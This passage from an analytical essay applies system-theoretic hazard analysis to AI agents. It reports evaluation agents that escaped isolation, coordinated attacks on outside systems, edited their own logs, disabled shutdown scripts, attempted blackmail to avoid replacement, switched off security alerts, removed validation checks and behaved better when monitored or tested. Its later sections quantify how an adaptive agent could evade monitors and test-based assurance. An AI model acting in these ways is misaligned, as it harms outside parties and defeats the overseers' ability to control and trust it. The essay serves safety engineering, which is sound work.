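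The human decisions were the easiest to foresee. Any analyst who included OpenAI's staff in the control structure would have listed a command to stop an evaluation and, using the four types, would have considered that the command might be missing or late. By 27 June, responders had traced an alert to agents using the repository as an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating, so the decision to resume on 7 July also involved poor feedback. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

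Analysts could also have listed "the agent contacts an outside system when the evaluation is meant to be isolated" as an unsafe control action (UCA) well before July. OpenAI had designed the environment's controls partly to prevent uncontrolled outbound network activity. Agents had still reached the internet by 26 May, and an internal team had noticed. The routes to the internet were much harder to list, because some relied on previously unknown flaws in the repository's software. A UCA doesn't have to specify a route, but the matching safety constraint holds only if engineers close every route.

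It is less clear whether an analyst would have identified the overlong runs as hazardous. Of the evaluation's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents became more likely to probe their surroundings the longer they worked. ExploitGym had already warned that some tasks might be impossible, so an analyst could have written "the system keeps an agent running on a task with no solution". To mark this as hazardous rather than wasteful, the analyst would have had to predict what a persistent agent does when it is stuck. There was a precedent on 8 May, when an agent whose task depended on files it could not download tried to get online through the repository.

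An analyst could have described the break-in in advance as "the agent acts on a system whose owner has not agreed", but probably not in much more detail. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. METR thinks the agents together achieved things that even long-lived agents of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. An analyst who examined one agent's commands at a time would have had trouble foreseeing this, especially where each agent's contribution was harmless in itself.

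The agents also tampered with records of their own actions. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, although every instance it noticed was a small test. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. In a control structure diagram, an analyst would normally have shown the transcript as feedback recorded by the evaluation system, and would not have included a command that let the agent alter it.

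### Lists that exist only as instructions

METR found that many of the agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks, but joined because they thought it would help the group. Of 533 agents active on the message board as the attack took off, more than 90% soon took part. So an agent may act outside a list of permitted actions even when the list is accurate and the agent has understood it.

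The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested this in simulations before OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026 it reported how often models completed supply chain attacks (attacks on software that other people's systems depend on) against targets outside the scope of the exercise. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while GPT-5.5 never did. When AISI narrowed the instructions to permit actions only against a list of local systems, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

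GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An STPA analyst could also record a UCA for the automated responder, which did not provide a refusal when the agent asked to attack something out of scope.

AISI obtained these figures with the classifiers that normally block such activity switched off, and it warns that the model may have behaved differently because it spotted signs of a simulation. OpenAI reports the opposite trend in its own evaluations, in which GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The two findings may be compatible, because AISI counted completed attacks, and a more capable model would complete more of them even if it were no more inclined to attack. But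 AISI also saw more unsanctioned activity of other kinds, such as fake identities, so greater ability is probably not the whole explanation.

AISI has also measured cheating more broadly, defining it as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to achieve a task's goal (Axios, *AI's alarming new skill*, 2026). Every model AISI tested on its cybersecurity evaluations tried to cheat at least some of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests.

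The wording "out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited" allows for the fact that no list of prohibitions will mention everything. AISI ran into this problem when it tested seven models on simulated networks over 122 runs, and it later disclosed that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. OpenAI explains that the prompt had named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, and that AISI had left internet access on so that agents could download tools. Most of the internet was therefore on neither list, although AISI intended the agents to attack only the simulated networks. Investigators identified 19 events, two of which involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another company's models.

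In July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. Someone had misconfigured a third party's test environment and left it connected to the open internet. The evaluations presumably called for breaking into systems, so the incident need not have involved any command outside the designed set. A context table could still have missed it, because designers who believed every reachable system was part of the test would not have included a row for real targets.

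### Describing commands by effect

Since nobody can list every instruction an agent might type, an analyst could list effects instead, such as "writes to resource R" or "contacts an outside system", and add a class for any other output. Let O be the set of everything the agent can output. For each named effect i, from 1 to k, let Eᵢ(s) be the set of outputs that would have that effect in state s. The remaining class is

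E₀(s) = O \ (E₁(s) ∪ … ∪ Eₖ(s))

Every output, including those nobody has thought of, now falls into at least one class in every state. The analyst can describe any unsafe output as "provides an output of class i" and any unsafe omission as a failure to provide one, so the labels are exhaustive again.

Suppose the coding agent that writes security fixes has a shell instead of a single Merge command. The original hazards were that unchecked code can act on production (HC-1) and that production remains vulnerable although a checked fix is ready (HC-2). The shell allows a wider range of actions, so we need to add a third hazard, that the agent acts on an outside system without the system owner's permission (HC-3).

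| Effect of the output | Giving it is hazardous when | Withholding it is hazardous when |
|---|---|---|
| Writes to production, directly or through code it starts | The change is unchecked (HC-1) | A checked fix is ready (HC-2) |
| Contacts an outside system | The owner has not agreed (HC-3) | Never, for these hazards |
| Changes what can reach production | Unchecked code gains access (HC-1) | Unchecked code has access that the agent is supposed to remove (HC-1) |
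| Any other output | A hazard would follow | A hazard would follow |

The row for writing to production is an improvement. The table for Merge marked the unchecked merge into the sandbox with the live database password as safe. The new table describes the same act by its effect, as a write to production by unchecked code, and so marks it as hazardous. Likewise, "contacts an outside system" covers what OpenAI's agents did in July, whichever flaw they used to get out.

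The row for any other output gives the analyst almost no information. They know only which effects these outputs don't have, so the only accurate context is "when a hazard would follow", which repeats the definition of a UCA. Pairing this class with the eight contexts of the earlier table adds 16 candidates, but the analyst has no basis for marking one context differently from another. Classifying these outputs as "provided" is correct but too broad to be informative.

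Naming more effects shrinks the remainder, but the analyst then needs a complete list of resources instead of a complete list of commands. Before May 2026, an analyst would have needed some imagination to list OpenAI's package repository as a place where agents could communicate. Broader effects would avoid this problem. The broadest, "causes HC-1", covers every way of causing HC-1 but doesn't help the analyst decide what to look for. A useful description has to be more general than the typed instruction and more specific than the hazard, and no rule determines how general it should be.

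Someone also has to work out which effects an output will have, and for programs in general this can't always be done in advance. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever finish running. Deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever write to a certain file is at least as hard. Reviewers can still recognise the effects of much ordinary code, and an operating system can block a write when a program attempts it, without having to predict it.

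### Making the list true by enforcement

Engineers can also make the list complete by putting a gate between the agent and the system that rejects any command not on an allowlist. If the coding agent can send only Run Tests, Propose Change and Merge, then A(SC) has three members and the closed-list assumption is as sound as it was for the train doors. But Propose Change and Merge both carry code, which could do almost anything once it runs. The allowlist limits the commands but not their effects, so the accident with the live password could still happen through a permitted Merge.

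In security, a sandbox is an isolated environment, which the coding agent's badly copied sandbox was not. An agent inside an isolated sandbox can issue any command but can reach only certain resources. If the isolation holds, nothing that runs inside can cause HC-1, so the analyst does not have to list the commands. But an agent in a completely sealed sandbox can't deliver a security fix or download the software it needs, so engineers have to leave some openings, and the analyst has to examine each one as a command or a channel.

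At OpenAI, agents had no direct internet access but got online through the package repository. OpenAI concluded that blocking direct access was not enough when agents could reach and exploit shared services with wider network access. On 5 and 6 July, its engineers blocked the vulnerable routes they knew about, but by 8 July agents were on the internet again through a different flaw.

A later test shows that designers can misjudge what their own configuration enforces. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In early December, AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest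 cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs. An error in the router's configuration had let the models reach protected internal services from the start. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that some of Windows' usual protections were off. Given these conditions, the result does not show that the models can get out of any sandbox, but it does suggest that even specialists can't be relied on to list the routes through a network they built themselves.

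Instructions are a much weaker form of enforcement, but they have some effect. In preliminary experiments after the July attack, OpenAI found that the system prompt and surrounding software of its coding product could cut agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure to less than 1% of its previous level. That reduction would leave seven or fewer of the 700 attacking agents, and so few might never have found one another. But a single agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the rest.

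Enforcing the action set with an allowlist gate also gives analysts a controller that suits STPA better than the agent does. The gate has two commands, Pass and Block, and a written rule that engineers can read. The context that matters most, whether a command is on the list, has only two values. "The gate provides Pass when the command is not on the list" is a precise UCA that engineers can test for. They also need to establish that each listed command does only what they think it does and that nothing can bypass the gate, neither of which was true for OpenAI's repository.

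OpenAI responded largely by shortening the list of permitted actions. It denied all outbound network access at first, required stronger isolation for every research workload, and eventually removed the repository from that environment. In August, when it set out precautions for GPT-6 Astra, it added restrictions on network and tool access and paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet the new requirements. A short list is easier to enforce and analyse, but an agent that cannot install software or look anything up will be less useful for most of the work companies want it to do.

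## Series of harmless steps toward an instrumental subgoal

An allowlist gate checks one command at a time, so an agent could pass every check and still end up with more access than anyone meant to give it. For example, it might request permissions one by one, always with a good reason, and an analyst might mark every request as safe. If the permissions are dangerous only in combination, the hazard seems to belong to the series, but the four types describe single commands. Listing more commands would not help, because the analyst may already have examined every command in the series.

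### Why an agent might gather access

In 2008, Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves. Nick Bostrom generalised the idea in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some subgoals improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes Stuart Russell's version: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead".

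Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this idea into a theorem. Their model is a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves among a finite number of states by choosing actions, and a reward function gives each state a number. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that earns the most reward over time, with future rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. They define the power of a state s as

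POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can earn starting from s. R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent can no longer affect. E is the average over many reward functions, and the factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. So a state has a lot of power if an agent starting there could do well under many different reward functions. If every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has power 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two states has power 2/3, the expected value of the higher of two such numbers.

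Suppose an agent reaches a fork where one branch leads to shutdown and the other leads to three states where it could stay for good. If the four end states have different rewards, those rewards can be arranged in 24 ways. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward goes to the end state with the highest reward, which is shutdown in 6 arrangements and a state on the other branch in 18. Turner and colleagues prove that, for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour the larger branch as favour the smaller one, provided that the larger branch contains a copy of the smaller one's options. They conclude that such agents tend to avoid shutdown.

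The result covers only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, although Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to generalise. "Most" gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, but designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so the rearrangements are not equally likely in practice. The theorem is also about where agents end up, and in some environments gaining power on the way is a detour for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power in their sense takes power away from others.

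Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that power may help with many goals, but agents have several goals at once and won't always sacrifice the others to gain it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his aims, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that neither the informal arguments nor Turner's theorem shows that AI agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "at least an element of truth" in instrumental convergence but thinks it may not predict much, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. He considers it more predictive for agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

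An STPA analyst needs a much weaker claim than the one Thorstad attacks. A coding agent can endanger a web service by collecting more access than it needs, regardless of what it would do with power over humanity. The analyst also doesn't have to show that agents usually do this, because STPA is a worst-case method.

### Five permission requests

In the earlier example of the coding agent that writes security fixes, the first hazard was that unchecked code can act on the production system (HC-1). Suppose the agent makes five requests over a few weeks.

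| Request | Permission | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run jobs on the build server | The tests are slow on the agent's own machine |
| 2 | Use the company's signing key | The test system rejects unsigned packages |
| 3 | Upload to the package store | Other tests need the packages |
| 4 | Choose which package versions production loads | One old version has a known flaw |
| 5 | Restart the production service | Some fixes take effect only after a restart |

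With all five permissions, the agent can build an unreviewed package, sign it, upload it, set production to load it and restart the service, all without using the Merge command. We assume it needs all five to do this. The earlier context table had variables only for the tests, the review and the target, so an analyst using it would probably mark every request as safe in all eight rows.

A defender of the four types can reply that the context is incomplete. Leveson and Thomas allow a context to include previous actions, so the analyst can write "the agent requests permission to restart production when it already holds the other four permissions" (HC-1). This is an ordinary UCA of the "provided" type. It also fits the safety-game proof, in which any run that ends in a hazard must at some step leave W, the set of states from which the controller can still guarantee safety. With four permissions,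 the agent is still in W because it can stay safe by not asking for the fifth. Asking takes it out of W because, in the worst case, an engineer approves the request.

The agent can request the five permissions in 5! = 120 orders, and in each of them the last request is the unsafe one. If the agent had asked in reverse order, the UCA would have been its request to run jobs on the build server. So the UCA may be the least alarming of the five requests. Changes elsewhere in the company can also change which request is the UCA. If operations staff start restarting production every night, the first four permissions are enough, and the fourth request in the table becomes the UCA.

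The wording of the hazard also matters. HC-1 says that unchecked code *can* act on production, so holding all five permissions is already hazardous. If the hazard were instead that unchecked code *acts* on production, the agent's fifth request would not take the run out of W when the agent is the player, because the agent could still refrain from using its permissions. But if the engineer is the player, the agent is part of the environment, and a worst-case agent uses every permission it has. The UCA is then "the engineer grants the fifth permission when the agent holds the other four". An analyst who examined only the agent's commands would therefore find nothing wrong with how it gathered access, and would miss the engineer's unsafe command.

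### Too many histories for a table

The defender's reply keeps the four types intact, but someone still has to fill in the table. Suppose the analyst adds the agent's last five steps to the context and distinguishes only four kinds of action: requesting access, changing a file, running a program and sending a message. The number of histories is

4⁵ = 1,024

Multiplying by the eight original contexts gives 8,192. In each context, the controller can give or withhold the command under analysis, which makes 16,384 candidates for a single command. Ten past steps would give more than eight million contexts, and an agent may take hundreds of steps in one session.

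All these rows would still not show the danger, because five access requests in a row count as one history, whether the agent asked for the permissions in the table or for five manuals. If the analyst replaces "requesting access" with requests for the five specific permissions, there are eight kinds of action, 8⁵ = 32,768 histories and 262,144 contexts. The table is then too detailed, with separate rows for all 120 orders in which the agent could collect the same five permissions.

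Analysts can avoid most of this by summarising the past. A summary is exact if, whenever two histories share it, every later series of commands and events leads to a hazard after both or after neither. Analysts can replace the history with an exact summary without losing anything. The table below compares three summaries for analysing a request.

| Summary | Values | Contexts | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
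| Number of the five permissions held | 6 | 48 | Does not show which permission is missing |
| Which of the five permissions the agent holds | 32 | 256 | Ignores routes that use any other permission |
| Whether the request would complete a route to production | 2 | 16 | Someone has to know all the routes |

"Total access held" is the natural name for the first summary, but a count of permissions is not an exact summary even in this small example. An agent with permissions 1 to 4 and an agent with permissions 2 to 5 both hold four. A request for permission 5, to restart production, completes the route for the first agent but adds nothing for the second, which already has it. A cautious analyst could treat both requests as hazardous, but this would cause some needless refusals. If the count includes every permission, it becomes much less useful, because access to a manual counts as much as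 access to the signing key.

The second summary is exact if only these five permissions matter. The third is the smallest and the closest to the hazard, and software could compute it from a map of which permissions lead where. If the map omits a route, the third summary will be wrong, as the earlier table was about the sandbox with the live password. Any summary must also include access that nobody formally granted, such as credentials the agent found in a file or received from another agent.

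Tarsney's point about ranking also applies to "total access", since it is unclear whether reading customer records is more or less access than restarting a server. Which gives an agent more power in general may depend on its goals, but an STPA analyst can instead rank access by the hazards it brings closer. One such measure is the smallest number of further permissions the agent would need to complete a route. In the example, this number starts at five and falls to one after the fourth grant. Engineers could require a second approval whenever a grant would reduce this number below two, which would give them a chance to intervene before the final request.

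### Two agents with different goals

Suppose two agents hold the first three permissions and request the fourth. One is trying to finish its current fix, while the other is trying to get its own code into production without review. Neither request is a UCA, because even with the fourth permission, the agent would still lack permission to restart production.

Their likely futures are very different. Suppose the engineer grants the fourth permission to both, the first agent goes on to request the fifth in one case out of a hundred, and the second always does. If engineers approve nine out of ten such requests, the chance that the agent ends up with all five permissions is

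- 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.9% for the first agent;
- 1 × 0.9 = 90% for the second.

If either agent asks for the fifth permission, the UCA is the same. A UCA statement leaves out the controller's goal and any mistaken beliefs because both are possible causes of the command, and analysts consider causes in the fourth step.

There is a good case for this division of labour. The constraint "the agent must not hold all five permissions" protects production from both agents, and engineers can enforce it without knowing which agent is which. This is useful because researchers disagree about how to measure goals, and a new version of a model may have different goals. A fifth type for "commands given with a harmful goal" would add nothing to the labels, since each such command is already provided or not provided in some context. It would also miss the well-meaning agent that collects dangerous access by accident.

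Because the fourth step starts from the UCAs and the first four requests are not UCAs, the method gives the analyst no reason to write scenarios about them. Nobody considers why the agent wanted the access until the fifth request, and by then the goal may have been visible for weeks. The remedy also depends on the agent's goal. Refusing the fifth request would probably be enough for the agent that is finishing a fix, but the other agent might look for another route.

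An analyst can partly close this gap by adding a hazard such as "the agent holds access that its current task does not require" (HC-4). Each unnecessary request then becomes a UCA by itself, with loss scenarios that cover the agent's goals. This hazard applies the principle of least privilege, a long-standing rule in computer security that a program should have only the access it needs. If the agent's tasks require all five permissions at different times, the added hazard helps only if the company also revokes permissions when a task ends. Failing to revoke them is another UCA, such as "the engineer does not revoke the signing permission when the task is finished".

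Leaving motive out of the types therefore seems sound, as long as the hazards include accumulated access as well as its final use. If they omit accumulated access, the types are still exhaustive as labels, but analysts may examine an agent's goals much too late.

Training the behaviour away has a similar problem, because developers can penalise only the grabs for power that they notice. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that power-seeking often leads to useful results that earn reward. Penalising the visible cases could therefore reward an agent for seeking power discreetly or where nobody is watching closely. An agent could do so discreetly through a series of reasonable requests, without hiding anything.

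### Experiments on instrumental behaviour

Researchers have tested whether trained models take steps that would serve many goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* mentions a 2023 finding that language models took the most power-seeking actions in games when fine-tuned to maximise the game's reward. In later experiments, researchers gave models tools and a task, and observed what the models did when someone was about to switch them off or replace them.

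*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) describes an experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which models had to solve a series of simple maths problems in a shell. Partway through, they received a notice that the computer would shut down if they went on to the next problem. Several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish, even when the instructions told them not to interfere with it. In some conditions, models did this up to 97% of the time.

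In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind questioned whether such results show self-preservation. They examined an earlier version of the experiment and argued that the models had received conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they stated that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. Schlatter and colleagues also found that the wording made a large difference. But the models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put their most important instructions. Ambiguity about priorities does not obviously explain this effect of placement.

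This dispute does not affect the third step of STPA. On either reading, the UCA is "the agent disables the shutdown mechanism when its operators have ordered it to allow shutdown", and its type is "provided". The two sides disagree about the loss scenario. If the cause is an ambiguous instruction, engineers can rewrite it, but if the cause is a learned tendency to protect unfinished work, they need to change the training or put the mechanism out of the agent's reach. Putting the mechanism out of reach would work in both cases, which supports the Handbook's practice of identifying the unsafe command before arguing about its cause.

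Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested 16 models in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Each model acted as an email agent at a fictional company and learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so these rates do not estimate how often agents would resort to blackmail in ordinary use.

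It is also unclear whether the models took the scenario to be real. In a further test, Claude Opus 4 had to state whether it thought so. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it said the scenario was real and 6.5% of those where it said the scenario was a test. This is evidence against the explanation that the model was merely playing along with an obvious test. But a model's stated belief may not be accurate, and the scenario was still artificial.

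Newer models have replaced all of these, so the rates are a poor guide to current agents. The experiments also measured blackmail and disabling a shutdown script, which are conspicuous acts that an analyst can recognise as UCAs without knowing the agent's earlier actions. The results are evidence that trained agents sometimes take instrumentally useful steps, but much weaker evidence that agents build up access through a series of harmless ones.

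The Hugging Face attack comes closer, since agents shared credentials and built on one another's discoveries. However, many joined because they thought it would help the group, so it isn't a clear case of agents seeking access for its own sake. The attack also shows that a dangerous series of steps can be spread across many agents.

### Combinations across controllers

Suppose the company splits the work among three agents. The first can run build jobs and use the signing key, the second can upload packages and choose the versions that production loads, and the third can restart production. No agent holds more than two of the five permissions, but together they can still put unchecked code into production, so a limit on each agent's access would not prevent this.

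*Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) extends STPA to teams of controllers that share a process. It adds *unsafe combinations of control actions* (UCCAs), built from the original four types. In the basic case, two controllers can each give two commands, u₁ and u₂.

Type 1-2 combinations cover whether each of the two controllers provides or does not provide each of the two commands. This gives 2⁴ = 16 rows, from neither controller providing anything to both providing everything. Type 3-4 combinations cover timing and duration. Their eight rows describe the order of events, such as one controller starting u₁ before the other stops u₂.

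The table below applies these combinations to two coding agents. The examples are not from Kopeikin and colleagues.

| Combination | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1-2: neither gives a command | Neither agent merges a checked fix, because each leaves it to the other | HC-2: production stays vulnerable although a checked fix is ready |
| Type 1-2: both give a command | Each agent merges a fix that passed its tests, but nobody has tested the two together | HC-1 |
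| Type 3-4: one starts before the other stops | One agent starts releasing a change before the other has finished testing it | HC-1 |

UCCAs therefore extend the analysis from one command to several at once, without adding a fifth way for a command to be unsafe. Examining several commands at once helps with cases like the earlier pump and valve, which had to start together.

An analyst could in principle reach the same results with ordinary UCAs by treating the other controllers as part of a worst-case environment. The first agent's decision to build an unchecked package would then be unsafe, because the other two might upload it and restart production. But almost anything the agent builds for testing would be unsafe for the same reason, and a constraint based on this UCA would stop it from doing its job. A combination identifies more specifically what engineers need to prevent, which is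 the first agent leaving the package unchecked and the other agents releasing it.

The number of combinations grows even faster than the number of histories. With n controllers that can each give m commands, Type 1-2 has 2ⁿᵐ rows. Three agents with five commands each would need 2¹⁵ = 32,768 rows for every context. Kopeikin and colleagues developed an algorithm to manage this growth and automate part of the work. Kopeikin's *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024) describes the algorithm as working by abstraction, so, like the summaries of access, it depends on grouping cases that really are alike.

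Analysts use Kopeikin's full method, STPA-Teaming, to look for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. A gap leaves nobody to give a necessary command, and an overlap allows two controllers to act at once. In a transfer, one controller may give up control before the other takes over. These three problems correspond roughly to "not provided", "provided" and the timing types. A mismatch, such as two controllers with different ideas of who is in charge, is closer to a cause and belongs with the loss scenarios.

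The analyst looks for those causes by working through nine features of teamwork, including shared authority, changing membership and whether the controllers' models of the situation agree. A separate classification describes a team's structure along seven dimensions, one of which is behavioural intent, which can be cooperative, adversarial or mixed. The method therefore explicitly includes motive in its description of the system, but not in its types of unsafe combination.

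Another dimension is whether controllers exchange information by messages, by observing one another, or not at all. An analyst working from the design of OpenAI's research environment would have recorded "not at all", since the agents were supposed to be isolated. The agents became a team only after they found a way to communicate, so the analyst would have had to foresee that channel to include them in a table of combinations.

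The evidence for the method comes mostly from aerospace. Kopeikin and colleagues classified 101 interactions from the aerospace literature and found that systems not yet in service had more complex forms of teamwork than those already in use, but they caution that the sample is not representative. In a case study of crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together, Kopeikin found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. In *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System*, Bishop applied the method to laser links between aircraft and identified scenarios caused by flawed coordination as well as by failed components. In both applications, the analysts knew before they started which controllers belonged to the team.

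## Controllers that adapt to safeguards

Analysts of AI agents, unlike analysts of aircraft teams and laser links, can't assume that the system behaves the same way in service as in a test. An agent may behave well in sessions it judges to be monitored and badly in others, or training may steer it toward behavior that the company's checks fail to catch. This limits how far engineers can trust a finished context table, but it does not create a fifth type of unsafe control action (UCA).

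### What a context table holds fixed

A policy is a rule for choosing commands based on everything the controller has observed. Thomas's function HP(H, SC, CA, Co) takes the hazard, the controller, the command and the context as arguments, but not the policy. A merge that lets unchecked code act on production is equally hazardous whether the agent merged by mistake or because it had worked out that nobody was watching.

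The safety-game proof covers every policy, including one that changes during a run, because the controller either gave or withheld some command at the step where the run left the safe set W.

A policy does determine how often UCAs happen. For a policy π, the rate of unsafe commands is

Σ P_π(c) × π(a | c)

where the sum runs over every command a and context c that the table marks as hazardous together. P_π(c) is how often the context arises, and π(a | c) is how often the policy gives the command in it. (For omissions, replace π(a | c) with 1 − π(a | c).) The table fixes which pairs are in the sum, while adaptation changes the size of the terms.

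The marks for other controllers can still depend on assumptions about the agent's policy. Suppose an engineer can let the coding agent work without supervision. An analyst who marks this as safe "when the agent has passed its safety tests" has assumed that the agent will keep behaving as it did in the tests. To avoid this, the analyst can treat the agent as part of the engineer's worst-case environment and assume it will do anything its access allows. The marks then no longer depend on the agent's policy, but the engineer can grant the agent very little under them.

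### Monitoring as a context variable

The context table for the coding agent's Merge command had variables for the tests, the review and the target. Adding "monitored or not" as a variable doubles the table to 16 contexts and 32 candidates. The version below groups similar rows and assumes that the sandbox is properly isolated.

| Change | Target | Monitored | Contexts | Giving Merge | Withholding Merge |
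|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked | Production | Yes | 1 | Safe | Hazardous (HC-2) |
| Checked | Production | No | 1 | Safe | Hazardous (HC-2) |
| Unchecked | Production | Yes | 3 | Hazardous (HC-1) | Safe |
| Unchecked | Production | No | 3 | Hazardous (HC-1) | Safe |
| Either | Sandbox | Yes | 4 | Safe | Safe |
| Either | Sandbox | No | 4 | Safe | Safe |

Eight candidates are hazardous, twice as many as before. The marks are the same with and without monitoring, so Thomas's simplifying software would remove the new column. Removing it does not change the constraints on the agent, but it deletes the one variable that an adaptive agent's behaviour depends on.

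Suppose two agents each work through 1,000 sessions, of which the company monitors 900. The steady agent merges an unchecked change into production in 1% of sessions, monitored or not. The adaptive agent never does so in monitored sessions but does so in 10% of unmonitored ones.

| Agent | Unsafe merges in 900 monitored sessions | Unsafe merges in 100 unmonitored sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 9 | 1 |
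| Adaptive | 0 | 10 |

Both agents make ten unsafe merges, but the monitor records nine of the steady agent's and none of the adaptive agent's. If the company responds to the adaptive agent's clean record by monitoring only half its sessions, the agent's unsafe merges will rise to 50 per 1,000. An agent might also delay a change until monitoring is down for maintenance. Engineers who gave the unmonitored rows low priority because such sessions were rare would have assumed that the agent doesn't time its unsafe changes to avoid monitoring.

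Leveson and Thomas don't allow an analyst to mark unchecked merges as safe in monitored sessions just because the monitor would stop them, since in the worst case the safeguard may not work or may not be enough. They also recommend starting STPA before anyone has designed the safeguards.

This rule is probably the method's best protection against adaptive controllers. If the analyst doesn't rely on the monitor when making a mark, an agent that learns to evade the monitor can't make the mark wrong.

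### Safeguards hidden in the variables

The rule doesn't help when a safeguard is part of a variable or a hazard. HC-1 covers only *unchecked* code acting on production, so it depends on the tests and the review to catch harmful changes. Suppose the agent learns which inputs the tests use and writes a fix that works only for those inputs. The tests pass, and a reviewer who relies on them approves the change. The table then marks the merge as safe and, because of HC-2, requires it.

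The analyst could reword HC-1 as "harmful code can act on production". The checked row for production would then be mixed, since it covers both harmless and harmful changes. Before the agent adapted, "checked" may have been a good stand-in for "harmless". Suppose 40 of every 1,000 changes are harmful, and the checks stop 38 of them while passing every harmless change. Then 2 of the 962 checked changes are harmful, or about 0.2%. If the agent's harmful changes come to look so much like good ones that the checks stop only 20, then 20 of the 980 checked changes are harmful, or about 2%. Merging harmful code was always hazardous, but a checked change is now about ten times as likely to be harmful, so the variable is worse at separating safe cases from unsafe ones.

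An agent can also change a safeguard directly. OpenAI uses auditing agents to search its models for bad behaviour. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that these audits found models that removed validation checks blocking their progress and fabricated records without telling the user. In an earlier internal case, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include notifications from the monitoring system and switched off security alerts.

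Switching off the alerts is an ordinary UCA of the "provided" type, even if the agent wasn't trying to evade anyone. But it also affects the rest of the table. Staff may keep treating later sessions as monitored when they are not, and any command whose safety depends on those alerts now has the wrong context. An analyst therefore needs a variable for the state of each safeguard and a list of the commands that could change it.

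### Whether a test would reveal a violation

Inverting a UCA gives a constraint such as "the agent must not merge an unchecked change into production". The constraint applies to every policy, but engineers still need a way to find out whether an agent will obey it. They can test the autobrake by simulating a takeoff and checking whether it brakes, because its process model has no variable for "this is a test".

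Ordinary software can have such a variable. In 2015, American regulators announced that some Volkswagen diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and fully turned on the emissions controls only during those tests. Investigators could in principle find that rule by reading the code, but a trained network has no such rule written down.

If an agent breaks a constraint in a share p of trials, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no violation in n trials is

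(1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent's true violation rate p is 1%, the chance of seeing no violations in 300 trials is about 5%, so 300 clean trials are fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 1%. If the agent recognises a share d of the tests and always obeys the constraint in those, its violation rate in tests falls to (1 − d)p. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, engineers need about 3,000 clean trials for the same assurance, and if it recognises every test, no number of trials is enough.

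The four types can represent this problem if the analyst examines the company as well as the agent. The UCA is "the company releases the agent when its only evidence of safety comes from tests that the agent can recognise", and its type is "provided". An analyst who examines only the agent's commands will write the right constraint on the agent but may never consider how to check it.

### The agent's beliefs and the adversary

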